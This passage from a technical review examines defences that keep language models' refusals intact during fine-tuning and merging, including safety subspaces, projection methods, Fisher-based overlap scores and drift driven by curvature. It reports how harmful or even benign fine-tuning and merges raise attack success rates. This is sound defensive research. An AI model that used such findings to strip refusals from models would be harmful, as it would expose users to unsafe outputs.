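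The next table shows results after LoRA training to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic, with some harmful examples mixed into the training data. The safe share is the percentage of answers to AdvBench prompts that Llama Guard classified as safe.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: safe share | Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: safe share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20% | 68% | 4% | 63% |
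| RESTA | 94% | 63% | 33% | 25% |
| Lisa | 98% | 67% | 89% | 45% |
| LSSF | 100% | 68% | 100% | 64% |

These results are excellent, and they barely changed when the team added more harmful examples to the training data. The comparison with RESTA is a little unfair because it used γ = 1, twice the original setting. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, a natural worry when the safe share is 100%.

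They claim that the safety subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general abilities. Their best evidence for separation comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained further to resist jailbreaks:

| Model | Safe share, AdvBench | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| After jailbreak training | 98% | 20.0 | 35.0 |
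| Original plus the projected safety vector | 98% | 68.5 | 81.9 |

So the projection kept the part of the update that improved safety and removed the part that hurt reasoning. But the subspace probably doesn't contain only safety, since the strongest directions in a layer's outputs on harmful prompts probably also carry grammar, topic and chat format. A small update within the subspace might do little harm to these other features. A random subspace of the same rank, or one built from harmless prompts, would be an informative control.

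The mathematical argument for the claim is weaker. It assumes that the damaging part of the safety vector has no effect on safety, and concludes that this part won't appear among the strongest output directions. But singular value decomposition ranks directions by size, regardless of their effect on safety.

The subspace isn't always small. At η = 0.9, the shares of directions kept in two matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so one of them must have kept more than 30%. Directions found before fine-tuning still work for repairs afterwards, which is some evidence that the subspace is stable but doesn't measure how far it moved. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* disputes that a separate safety subspace exists.

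### Merges that reduced safety

People also merge models to combine their skills, and this can weaken refusals without any further training. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with models specialised in mathematics and code, all descended from the same base model. Alone, the instruct model had an ASR of 21.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 42.0% for the mathematics model and 61.3% for the code model. The merged models scored as follows:

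| Merging method | ASR with mathematics model | ASR with code model |
|---|---|---|
| Model Stock | 36.0% | 17.3% |
| Breadcrumbs | 33.0% | 39.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5% | 38.0% |
| TIES | 35.8% | 45.0% |
| LED-Merging | 21.0% | 14.8% |

Seven of the eight merges by existing methods were less safe than the instruct model. A merged model can also be less safe than both of its parents. Mistral-7B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 54.8% and a Mistral mathematics model had 46.0%, but merging them with TIES gave 62.0%. TIES drops the smallest weight changes and, where the two models' changes to a weight have opposite signs, keeps the one with the larger magnitude.

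Ma and colleagues' method, LED, uses gradients to estimate which weights matter for each skill, and leaves out changes to weights that matter for more than one. It brought the Mistral merge down to 16.0%. However, it did not combine the skills well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the mathematics model scored 81.1% and 79.0% on GSM8K separately, but 49.9% when merged with LED. The other methods with usable results also stayed below 60%.

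Some merges are meant to partly undo alignment. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) averaged instruct models with their base models to make the instruct models less overconfident. With 70% instruct weights, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 29.1% for the instruct model and 31.5% for the base model. But toxicity increased as the share of base weights grew. Smaller models were more sensitive to the exact share, so a λ that works for one model may not suit a smaller one.

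Merging two models that are both meant to be safe can still lose some of their safety behavior. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreaks and another to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a four-level scale. Their equal-weight merges refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, close to the refusal model's 88%. But grading accuracy fell from the grading model's 77.0% to at most 12.9%, which is worse than guessing.

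The two updates were almost orthogonal (cosine 0.011), so they weren't moving the weights in opposite directions. The refusal update was four to five times as long as the other in each layer, and Choudhary and colleagues think it overwhelmed the other update. When they shortened the refusal update by training on less refusal data, three of the four merging methods still scored 10.5% or less on grading. The fourth reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%.

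Another possible explanation is that equal weighting halves the grading update, and half may be too little to produce the skill even without a competing update. Testing the grading model merged only with the original Gemma, at λ = 0.5, would distinguish between the two explanations.

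## Tests of whether safety has its own subspace

Zhou and colleagues claim that the subspace LSSF uses is isolated from a model's general abilities. If so, removing harmful changes from an update should barely reduce performance on the user's task. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five models and did not find one (*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, 2025). The ICLR 2026 version has a slightly more cautious title, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*.

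### What a separate subspace would predict

Ponkshe and colleagues set two criteria for a safety subspace:

1. Updates that change safety, whether they come from alignment training or from harmful fine-tuning, should lie mostly inside it.
2. Updates for unrelated tasks should barely overlap with it, and the part that falls inside should leave safety unchanged.

Suppose weight space has three dimensions and refusals depend only on the first. Harmful training moves the model by (−4, 0, 0) and mathematics training moves it by (0, 3, 2). Training on both might then move it by (−4, 3, 2), and deleting the first entry would remove the harm without affecting the mathematics. But if learning mathematics also requires movement along the first dimension, the same deletion would remove some of the mathematics too.

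Adding LSSF's projected safety vector left reasoning scores unchanged, so at least one safety update can leave other abilities intact. The evidence for LSSF does not address the second criterion, which is whether updates for other abilities leave safety intact.

### Building the alignment subspace

The team start from the same difference that Safe LoRA and AsFT use, the aligned weights minus the base weights. For each matrix they decompose this difference and keep the k leading output directions, which are the first k columns of U:

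```
W_aligned − W_base = U Σ Rᵀ
P = U_k U_kᵀ

parallel projection:     ΔW → P ΔW
orthogonal projection:   ΔW → (I − P) ΔW
energy kept:             ‖P ΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²
```

Parallel projection keeps the part of an update inside the subspace, and orthogonal projection removes it. "Energy" is squared length. The team set k at 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99% of the matrix's smaller dimension. P therefore leaves out some directions even when the alignment difference has full rank, which avoids the main problem with Safe LoRA's projector.

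After a finished update is projected, it is added back to the aligned model, and the resulting model is tested. Two controls use the same k. "Random-K" picks k columns of U at random, and "Random" takes the leading k directions of a random matrix. If the leading alignment directions do no better than the controls, they have no special role.

The alignment difference also contains instruction tuning. The team therefore repeated the weight tests with differences from safety-only training of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B.

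### Useful and harmful learning use the same directions

In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini grade answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5.

The retained energy rose linearly with k for both harmful and useful updates, at the same rate as in the random controls. Neither kind of update was concentrated in the leading alignment directions, which counts against the first criterion.

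The leading directions did have more effect on behaviour than random ones. This table shows the results of keeping k at 25%, with the Random-K control:

| Model | Maths: aligned | Leading | Random-K | Full update | Harm: aligned | Leading | Random-K | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 21% | 16% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% | 53% | 50% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
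| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% | 64% | 63% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 24% | 23% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% | 74% | 75% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 2.12 |

The leading directions produced more of the mathematics gain than random directions did in four of the five models, and more of the harm in all five. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, and that they are not specific to safety.

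They also say that the directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally, which is too strong for the two largest models. In Llama-2-7B, the leading directions kept 36% of the increase in harmfulness and 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 10% and 30% for random directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the leading directions increased harmfulness but not accuracy. The mathematics gains in these models are only seven to ten points, so rounding matters, but the results don't rule out some link between the leading directions and safety.

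The safety-only version is a weaker test than it sounds. After safety training, the two models still scored 3.41 and 3.54 for harmfulness, down from 4.13 and 4.27 for their base models. Since both were still unsafe, the difference between each model and its base may contain little of what makes a well-aligned model refuse.

### Removing the subspace from a contaminated update

The second experiment is closer to the problem defences try to solve. The team fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then tried to remove the harmful part by orthogonal projection. They report that utility and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions, and that removing the leading directions reduced utility more than removing random ones.

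Their table of scores has the label "parallel", and the scores rise with k, so it appears to show what happens when the leading directions stay in. Here is the row for Qwen-2.5-3B, with each score also expressed as a share of the full update's effect:

| k | Maths accuracy | Share of maths gain | Harmfulness | Share of increase in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 61% | 0% | 1.47 | 0% |
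| 1% | 63% | 17% | 1.49 | 4% |
| 25% | 64% | 25% | 1.58 | 21% |
| 50% | 65% | 33% | 1.69 | 42% |
| 75% | 68% | 58% | 1.76 | 56% |
| 99% | 69% | 67% | 1.83 | 69% |
| Full update | 73% | 100% | 1.99 | 100% |

At 50%, for example, accuracy is 4 points above the aligned model's, out of a full gain of 12, and harmfulness is 0.22 higher, out of a full increase of 0.52. The third and last columns rise together, and no choice of k gives most of the accuracy gain without most of the increase in harmfulness. If the leading directions held the harm and little of the mathematics, the last column would approach 100% while the third stayed low.

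The model gets only two-thirds of the gain at 99%, probably because of the shape of its matrices. Some matrices in the feed-forward layers have several times as many outputs as inputs, and k can't exceed the smaller number. With 8,000 outputs and 2,000 inputs, a k of 99% covers only 1,980 of the 8,000 output directions. The percentages therefore overstate how much of the update remains.

The differences are also small. If every answer were either a refusal graded 1 or a fully harmful answer graded 5, a mean of 1.47 would correspond to 12% harmful answers and 1.99 to 25%. At 50%, the Random-K control scored 1.62, which is 0.07 below the leading directions, or about nine fewer fully harmful answers in 500. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so accuracies near 65% have a standard error of about 1.3 points.

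The random controls may contain a copying error. For both Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-2-7B, six of the ten harmfulness scores for the controls match those from the harmful-only experiment to two decimal places, although the updates are different. The claim that leading directions differ from random ones depends on these controls, but the joint rise in the table above does not.

The team ruled out two simpler explanations in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models. MMLU scores stayed within about a point at every setting, so projection did not damage general ability. The models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, so they had not become safer by refusing everything. Projecting one layer at a time in the 1.5B model gave no cleaner separation in any of the ten layers tested.

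### Overlap between updates

Even if the alignment difference is a poor place to look, a safety subspace might exist elsewhere. The third experiment therefore compares the updates with one another, using a measure called mode subspace overlap (MSO). For each of two updates, the team take the smallest number of leading output directions that holds a chosen share η of the energy. With these directions as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂:

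```
MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)
expected for random subspaces = max(k₁, k₂) / d
```

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions in the two subspaces, and d is the dimension of the space. MSO is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one, and 0 if the two are orthogonal. If one update mainly uses the first and second of four directions and another mainly uses the second and third, they share one direction out of two, so MSO is 0.5, which is also the chance level. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance level for two subspaces of the same size would be only 0.0005.

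Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite directions, but reversing an update's sign does not change its subspace. If safety had its own subspace, the two updates should therefore overlap especially strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates never had the largest overlap in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates usually overlapped most.

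This may partly reflect how the team made the updates. The useful and harmful runs started from the same weights and used the same optimiser and settings, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training of the base model. But that explanation does not fit the safety-only models, where the useful update overlapped most with the safety update even though the useful and harmful runs again shared a starting point.

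MSO can also miss a small safety subspace. It compares the directions that account for the most of an update's squared length, and a few directions could control refusals while accounting for very little of it. The experiment is good evidence against a safety subspace that dominates these updates, but weaker evidence against a small one.

### Overlap between activations

The fourth experiment applies MSO to activations. The team tested three versions of each model: the aligned model, the model fine-tuned on mathematics, and the model fine-tuned on contaminated data. They gave each version 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and recorded the activations for the last generated token.

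Harmful and useful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. Results were similar for earlier tokens and when the team replaced the mathematics prompts with harmless prompts from a set about refusals.

Despite these results, the model can still represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Suppose that activations have two coordinates. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the format of the prompt, and the second is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The first coordinate holds 99% of the energy in both groups, so at η = 0.95 their leading subspaces are identical and MSO is 1. The second coordinate still separates the groups perfectly. Cao and colleagues found this kind of separation in all of their fine-tuned models.

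Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find single activation directions that control refusal in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that such directions are specific to safety and keep their role after the weights change. Many weight-space defences need something close to this claim to be true, because they choose their directions once and use them throughout training.

### Do different safety data find the same region?

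A safety region should also be the same whichever harmful prompts a researcher uses to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for several methods that select individual weights or neurons. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful prompts and divided the number of components that all ten regions shared by the number that appeared in at least one. They then removed the components that the same method marked as important for ordinary requests, and measured the overlap again:

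| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | After removing utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights, by effect on the layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that these methods do not find a stable safety region. This is fair, but for most of the methods the overlap is far above chance. When SNIP selected the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap was 0.29, while ten random selections of 1% would share almost nothing. There seems to be a common core of weights, along with many others that depend on the prompts.

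The drop in the last column supports Ponkshe and colleagues, because it means the core has a higher proportion of components used for ordinary requests than the rest of the region. Freezing the core will therefore restrict ordinary learning, while freezing only the rest will protect a set of components that changes with the choice of prompts.

The choice of prompts also matters in practice. For safety neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a tenth prompt set from the same source as eight of the others reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the original authors' set last reduced it by 23.7%. Li, Su and colleagues say their results show inconsistency, but they do not deny that the methods can work.

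### What projecting a finished update leaves untested

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that subspace-based defences face fundamental limitations. Their weight experiments directly test one kind of defence, which removes output directions from an update after training. Several methods in earlier sections work differently, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

One difference is between outputs and inputs. Like SaLoRA's projector, P removes a direction from the layer's output for every prompt. (The text calls the directions right singular vectors, but the formulas use the left ones.) Suppose that harmful prompts produce the input (1, 0), mathematics prompts produce (0, 1), and fine-tuning has changed the response to both along the same output direction:

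```
ΔW = | 1  1 |      (I − P) ΔW = | 0  0 |      ΔW P_in = | 0  1 |
     | 0  0 |                   | 0  0 |                | 0  0 |
```

Removing the output direction deletes the whole change, while multiplying from the right by a projector P_in that removes the harmful input deletes only the change for harmful prompts. GuardSpace and WSR-Tune both build their directions from inputs, so they could separate two kinds of learning that share all their output directions. The overlap between activations suggests that separation by input will also be imperfect, but GuardSpace's null space consists of the weakest directions in harmful activations, which MSO does not measure.

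Removing a weight change after training can also have a different effect from blocking it during training. Suppose a task needs two weight changes, a and b, to add up to 2, and only a damages refusals. Ordinary gradient descent from zero reaches a = b = 1. Deleting a afterwards halves the progress towards the target. If the trainer instead holds a at zero from the start, training continues until b = 2, and the model learns the whole task without any damage to refusals. Projecting a finished update therefore can't show whether the model could have learned the task another way. If the task depends on a alone, holding a at zero prevents the model from learning the task at all.

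The experiments also do not test subspaces built from safety gradients. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) supports SPF's finding that one refusal example is enough to locate the main safety direction. But a subspace that is easy to find is not necessarily separate, because ordinary tasks may need the same directions. The conflicts that Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed SPF to remove could not occur if task gradients were orthogonal to the safety subspace.

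*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses projection to protect general abilities rather than safety. The method estimates gradients for general abilities from a few small datasets and removes those directions from the safety gradient during alignment training. This protects the measured abilities only to first order and for a small step, so it is not evidence of a fixed boundary between safety and everything else.

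Kim and colleagues respond to the finding of entanglement by arguing that protection depends on the coordinates in which a trainer freezes weights. This is true of methods that freeze individual entries, but it is a weaker answer to Ponkshe and colleagues, whose subspaces are the same in any coordinates. A stronger reply is that WSR-Tune takes its directions from a different source, the inputs from safety examples.

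Another proposal is to look for safety in the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves that a safety subspace can be recovered from these features with arbitrarily small error, while searching the original activations leaves an error that can't be eliminated. If the proof's assumptions hold in real models, some of the negative results could come from searching in the wrong representation. But the proof assumes a set of safety-relevant features, so it can't establish that such a set exists separately from other abilities.

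### How partial protection is possible

A defence does not need safety and the user's task to be completely separate. Let c be the cosine between the task gradient g and the safety gradient s, and suppose that the two conflict. Removing the part of g along s gives a corrected gradient d, for which:

```
s·d = 0
g·d = (1 − c²) ‖g‖²
```

To first order, a small step along −d leaves the safety loss unchanged and keeps a share 1 − c² of the task improvement:

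| Size of the cosine | Task improvement kept |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 19% |

In a large model, a cosine of 0.3 would be far more overlap than random directions would have, and clear evidence of entanglement. Yet a trainer could remove it and lose 9% of the progress per step. Removing the overlap with a subspace of many directions loses more, because the fraction lost is the share of g's squared length that lies in the subspace. "Entangled" can therefore describe both an easily fixed problem and a hopeless one, and MSO does not distinguish between them.

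In the GuardSpace ablation by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the projector provided nearly all of the protection but lowered accuracy only from 28.6% to 28.0%. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that safety gains reduce utility proportionally. It is compatible with the experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues, because GuardSpace restricts inputs and does so throughout training.

Safe LoRA is closer to what they tested, because it edits a finished update using the alignment difference. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA on four models and four harmless tasks. They tried different ranks, layers and lengths of training, and chose the most accurate version of each method. Safe LoRA had a lower rate of harmful answers in 11 of the 16 comparisons, once by only 0.02 points, and a higher rate in five. It was less accurate than ordinary LoRA in 11 of the 16.

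Individual results vary widely. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and accuracy from 68.5% to 67.8%. Choosing the safest version instead reduced harmful answers to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%. On science questions, even the most accurate Safe LoRA version of the same model increased harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7% and reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9%. Qwen-3-4B improved on both measures on GSM8K. Some of the largest apparent safety gains came from multiple-choice training, where Llama Guard is unreliable.

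A method that removes part of an update without reliably separating its harmful and useful effects would likely produce such mixed results. Shrinking an update, as linear merging does, can also help on its own.

A more direct test would apply the alignment projector at every training step and compare it with a random projector of the same rank, on both the input and output sides. If the alignment projector gave no better accuracy than the random one at the same ASR, the conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues would also hold for constraints applied during training. If it gave better accuracy, the alignment directions would be useful for defence even though they also serve ordinary learning.

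## Why training can drift out of the safe region

Projection and freezing are only needed if ordinary training overlaps with the directions that refusals depend on. In a space of billions of dimensions, an unrelated update should almost miss a small safety-sensitive subspace. Springer and colleagues prove that a random update of length η in n dimensions has an expected safety loss of about:

```
η² × (sum of the Fisher eigenvalues) / 2n
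```

Suppose a thousand of a model's eight billion weight-space directions each have a Fisher eigenvalue of 100, and the rest have eigenvalues of zero. To second order, a random update of length 1 would then change the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about 0.000006. The same estimate would be 50 if the update lay entirely along one of those thousand directions.

Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this formula predicts. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on standard instruction data sharply reduced refusals in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo within five steps. They suggest that the update may overlap with the sensitive directions from the start and do damage immediately, or that it may start out orthogonal to them and curve towards them as training continues. Their theory is mainly about the second case, because it would affect even a trainer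 who had checked that the first step was harmless.

### How an orthogonal start can curve

Springer and colleagues treat training as a continuous path θ(t), where t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by their size. The weights move at velocity −g, where g is the gradient of the task loss. As the weights move, g changes too, so the path bends. To second order:

```
θ(t) − θ* = − t g + (t²/2) ∇g·g + smaller terms
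```

Here θ* is the aligned model, and ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, which describes how each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. If g is orthogonal to the sensitive directions, the first term does no damage. The second term can still have a component along those directions, and it grows with the square of t.

A model with two weights is enough to see this. Suppose that safety depends only on s, the task depends mostly on u, and both start at 0:

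```
safety loss = 50 s²
task loss   = −u + 0.2 s u
```

At the start, the task gradient is 0 for s and −1 for u, so the first step raises u and leaves s unchanged. A trainer who checked only that step would find no conflict with safety. But once u is above 0, a negative s lowers the task loss through the term 0.2su. The gradient for s is then 0.2u, so training lowers s, and does so faster as u grows.

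| t | s | u | Safety loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.03 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 8.2 | −2.22 |

Doubling the training time roughly quadruples s. The safety loss depends on the square of s, so it rises about sixteenfold, consistent with the fourth-power law.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues define three properties that together make up the Alignment Instability Condition:

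1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all of the Fisher information for the safety skill lies in d directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least λ.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient at the aligned model has almost no component in those directions (at most ε).
3. **Curvature coupling.** The acceleration ∇g·g does have a component in them. After weighting by the square root of the Fisher matrix, its length is at least γ.

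In the example, the safety loss 50s² corresponds to a Fisher value of 100 for s, so λ = 100. The acceleration along s is −0.2, so γ = √100 × |−0.2| = 2.

In the theory, the movement into the sensitive directions, weighted in the same way, grows at least as fast as γt²/2, apart from smaller terms. The safety loss is about half the square of this movement, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. With γ = 2, that is 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2, close to the values in the table.

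The paper states the final law as a loss proportional to λγ²t⁴, but the factor λ should not be there. The definition of γ includes the square root of the Fisher matrix, so γ² already contains one factor of λ. Doubling the sensitivity in the example to 200 doubles both γ² and the safety loss, but the law as stated would give a fourfold increase. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with γ²t⁴. The extra λ doesn't affect the fourth power, but it would mislead anyone who used the formula to compare models.

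The proof has a more serious gap. It subtracts an error term that grows as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The paper states the law for every t from zero up to some limit, and in that range the error term could cancel the whole effect.

### The safe region can curve as well

The cancellation can really happen. Suppose we keep the task loss and change the safety loss to:

```
safety loss = 50 (s + 0.1 u²)²
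```

This example has the same Fisher matrix at the starting point as before, with 100 for s and 0 for u, and all three parts of the condition hold with the same values. But the safe weights now lie along the curve s = −0.1u² instead of the line s = 0. Ordinary training happens to follow almost the same curve, so the safety loss is only about 0.01 at t = 2.

The example is contrived, since the training path for a task won't generally bend the same way as the safe region. But it shows that the condition as stated does not guarantee damage. The direction of the safe region can change along the path, and measuring only at the aligned model doesn't show how it changes.

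Springer and colleagues consider this rotation in an appendix. They assume that the Fisher matrix changes at a limited rate as the weights move, and use a standard result to bound how far its leading eigenvectors can turn. In the main text, they say that rotation adds only constant factors and lower-order corrections. But the correction in the appendix is ρt², which has the same order in t as the drift it could cancel, γt²/2. They therefore also require in the appendix that γ exceed ρ (the formula seems to need γ > 2ρ), and the curved example doesn't meet this requirement.

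In a later abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, write that curvature "can" cause drift into sensitive regions, and describe conditions under which "static first-order protection can fail". This more cautious claim is easier to defend than the original paper's description of the damage as inevitable.

### Projection at every step

The theorem covers unconstrained training, so it doesn't directly show that projection fails. In the first example, the term 0.2su still produces a gradient for s, but a trainer who removes the s component from every gradient keeps s at exactly 0. The task loss reaches −2.0 at t = 2 instead of −2.22, so the model makes 90% as much progress on the task and loses no safety.

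Springer and colleagues argue that projection captures the sensitive directions at only one point in training, so training will eventually bend back into sensitive regions unless the trainer keeps updating the subspace. If the trainer projects every step, curvature of the task loss can't cause this by itself. The projector has to be wrong, either from the beginning or because the sensitive directions have rotated since the trainer measured them.

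The curved safe region is a case of rotation. Holding s at 0 is then the wrong constraint, because safety requires s to fall as u rises:

| Safety loss at t = 2 | Safe region straight | Safe region curved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.2 | 0.01 |
| s removed from every step | 0 | 8 |

When the safe region is curved, keeping the projector fixed causes nearly all of the damage. If the trainer measures the sensitive direction at k evenly spaced points, including the start, the final safety loss in this example is 8/k². Measuring once gives a loss of 8, measuring again halfway to u = 2 reduces it to 2, and ten measurements reduce it to 0.08, so occasional updates may be enough. The SafeAnchor results are at least consistent with this, since Guo and colleagues found that the model stayed safer when they updated the subspace between domains.

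How much rotation matters also depends on the constraint. Springer and colleagues cite GuardSpace as an example of projection away from a sensitive subspace, but their argument fits GuardSpace poorly. An exact null-space constraint holds however far the weights move, so there is no rotation to track for the protected prompts. Rotation is more of a problem for methods that remove a safety gradient, because that gradient is accurate only near the weights where the trainer computed it.

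### How low is the rank?

Under the first part of the condition, safety depends on a small number of weight directions. To test this, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts with labelled answers. For each weight matrix, they compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection and formed a Fisher matrix from the results. In every layer, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest.

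Part of this pattern follows from the sample size. A Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients has a rank of at most 100, so at least 3,996 of its 4,096 eigenvalues must be zero for any model. The decline among the first 100 eigenvalues is more informative, but the measurement would have to be repeated with several thousand examples to show whether the rank stays low.

The paper also derives low rank from an assumption about activations. If a layer's outputs on safety prompts, and the gradients with respect to those outputs, lie in r of its d output dimensions, then the layer's Fisher matrix has rank at most r × d. With r = 10 and d = 4,096, the limit is 40,960 directions out of 16.8 million, or about 0.24%. That share is small, but a random update would overlap with it about 20,000 times as much as with a share of one in eight million.

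Low-rank safety directions also aren't necessarily specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al.) found that safety shares its directions with general learning. If so, fine-tuning on a user's task may need to move the weights along them.

### The overlap score

In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues tested whether overlap with the Fisher matrix predicts harm. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each update:

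```
overlap score = (R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW)
```

R flattens the weight change and compresses it with the same random projection as before. Without the compression, the score would be twice the KL divergence estimate that Fisher penalties use.

Three of the datasets were benign, and one consisted of 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The other three were "seemingly benign". Two of those contained risky financial advice and bad medical advice. The third was a set of 100 ordinary Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. A separate model graded the harmfulness of answers to 520 AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5:

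| Training data | Full: Qwen3-1.7B | Full: Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA: Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA: Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
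| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama model stayed at 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries and on mathematics.

Under full fine-tuning, the harmful dataset and the two bad-advice datasets had clearly higher overlap scores than the benign ones. This supports the idea that safety damage goes with movement in directions where the Fisher matrix is large. But the selected Alpaca examples did not score clearly higher than the benign data, although they raised the Llama model's harmfulness to 3.70. This is the overlap score's most important failure, because these were the only "seemingly benign" examples without bad advice. The GSM8K result for Qwen is also a problem, because the dataset is grouped with the low-overlap benign data but raised harmfulness from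 1.24 to 3.42.

Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which make the original Fisher matrix less reliable as a guide, or that curvature matters more when the form of the update is restricted. Either could be true. Users would most want the score for LoRA, since most defences in this literature use it, but that is currently the setting where the score is least reliable.

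The score also depends on the size of the update. Doubling ΔW quadruples the score, even though the update's direction stays the same. Dividing the score by the squared length of the update would isolate the effect of direction. The score can only be computed from the finished update, so users can treat it as a warning before safety testing but not before training. *Skin-Deep* (2026) instead presents an activation-based diagnostic meant to identify fragile refusals before any fine-tuning.

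### Has anyone measured the fourth power?

Springer and colleagues did not test the t⁴ law for safety loss, which would require tracking the loss during training. They measured the Fisher spectrum at the start and the harmfulness and overlap at the end. A high final overlap score doesn't help test the law, because the score would be high whether the update overlapped with the sensitive directions from the first step or curved into them later.

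The indirect evidence they give is that models sometimes stay safe for several steps and then fail quickly. A fourth-power law does have this shape. But so does steady movement along a single sensitive direction. In the one-weight model from the discussion of Fisher information, where the refusal rate is 1/(1 + e^−θ), suppose training lowers θ by 1 at each step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
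|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 99% | 97% | 93% | 83% | 65% | 40% | 20% |

The refusal rate barely changes at first and then collapses even though the path is straight, so a threshold in behaviour is weak evidence of curvature.

A collapse within five steps is even harder to attribute to a t⁴ law, since fourth powers grow very slowly at first. Direct overlap is a simpler explanation for such early damage. If the initial gradient in the two-weight example also had a small component of 0.05 along s, direct overlap would move s by −0.05t and curvature by −0.1t². Direct overlap would contribute more until t = 0.5, even though the initial component is only a twentieth as large as the task gradient.

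The third part of the condition may be easier to test than the paper suggests. Springer and colleagues say that computing the curvature is too expensive, which is true of the full matrix ∇g. But the condition only needs the product ∇g·g, and a trainer can estimate that from two gradients:

```
∇g·g ≈ [ g(θ* + h g) − g(θ*) ] / h      for a small h
```

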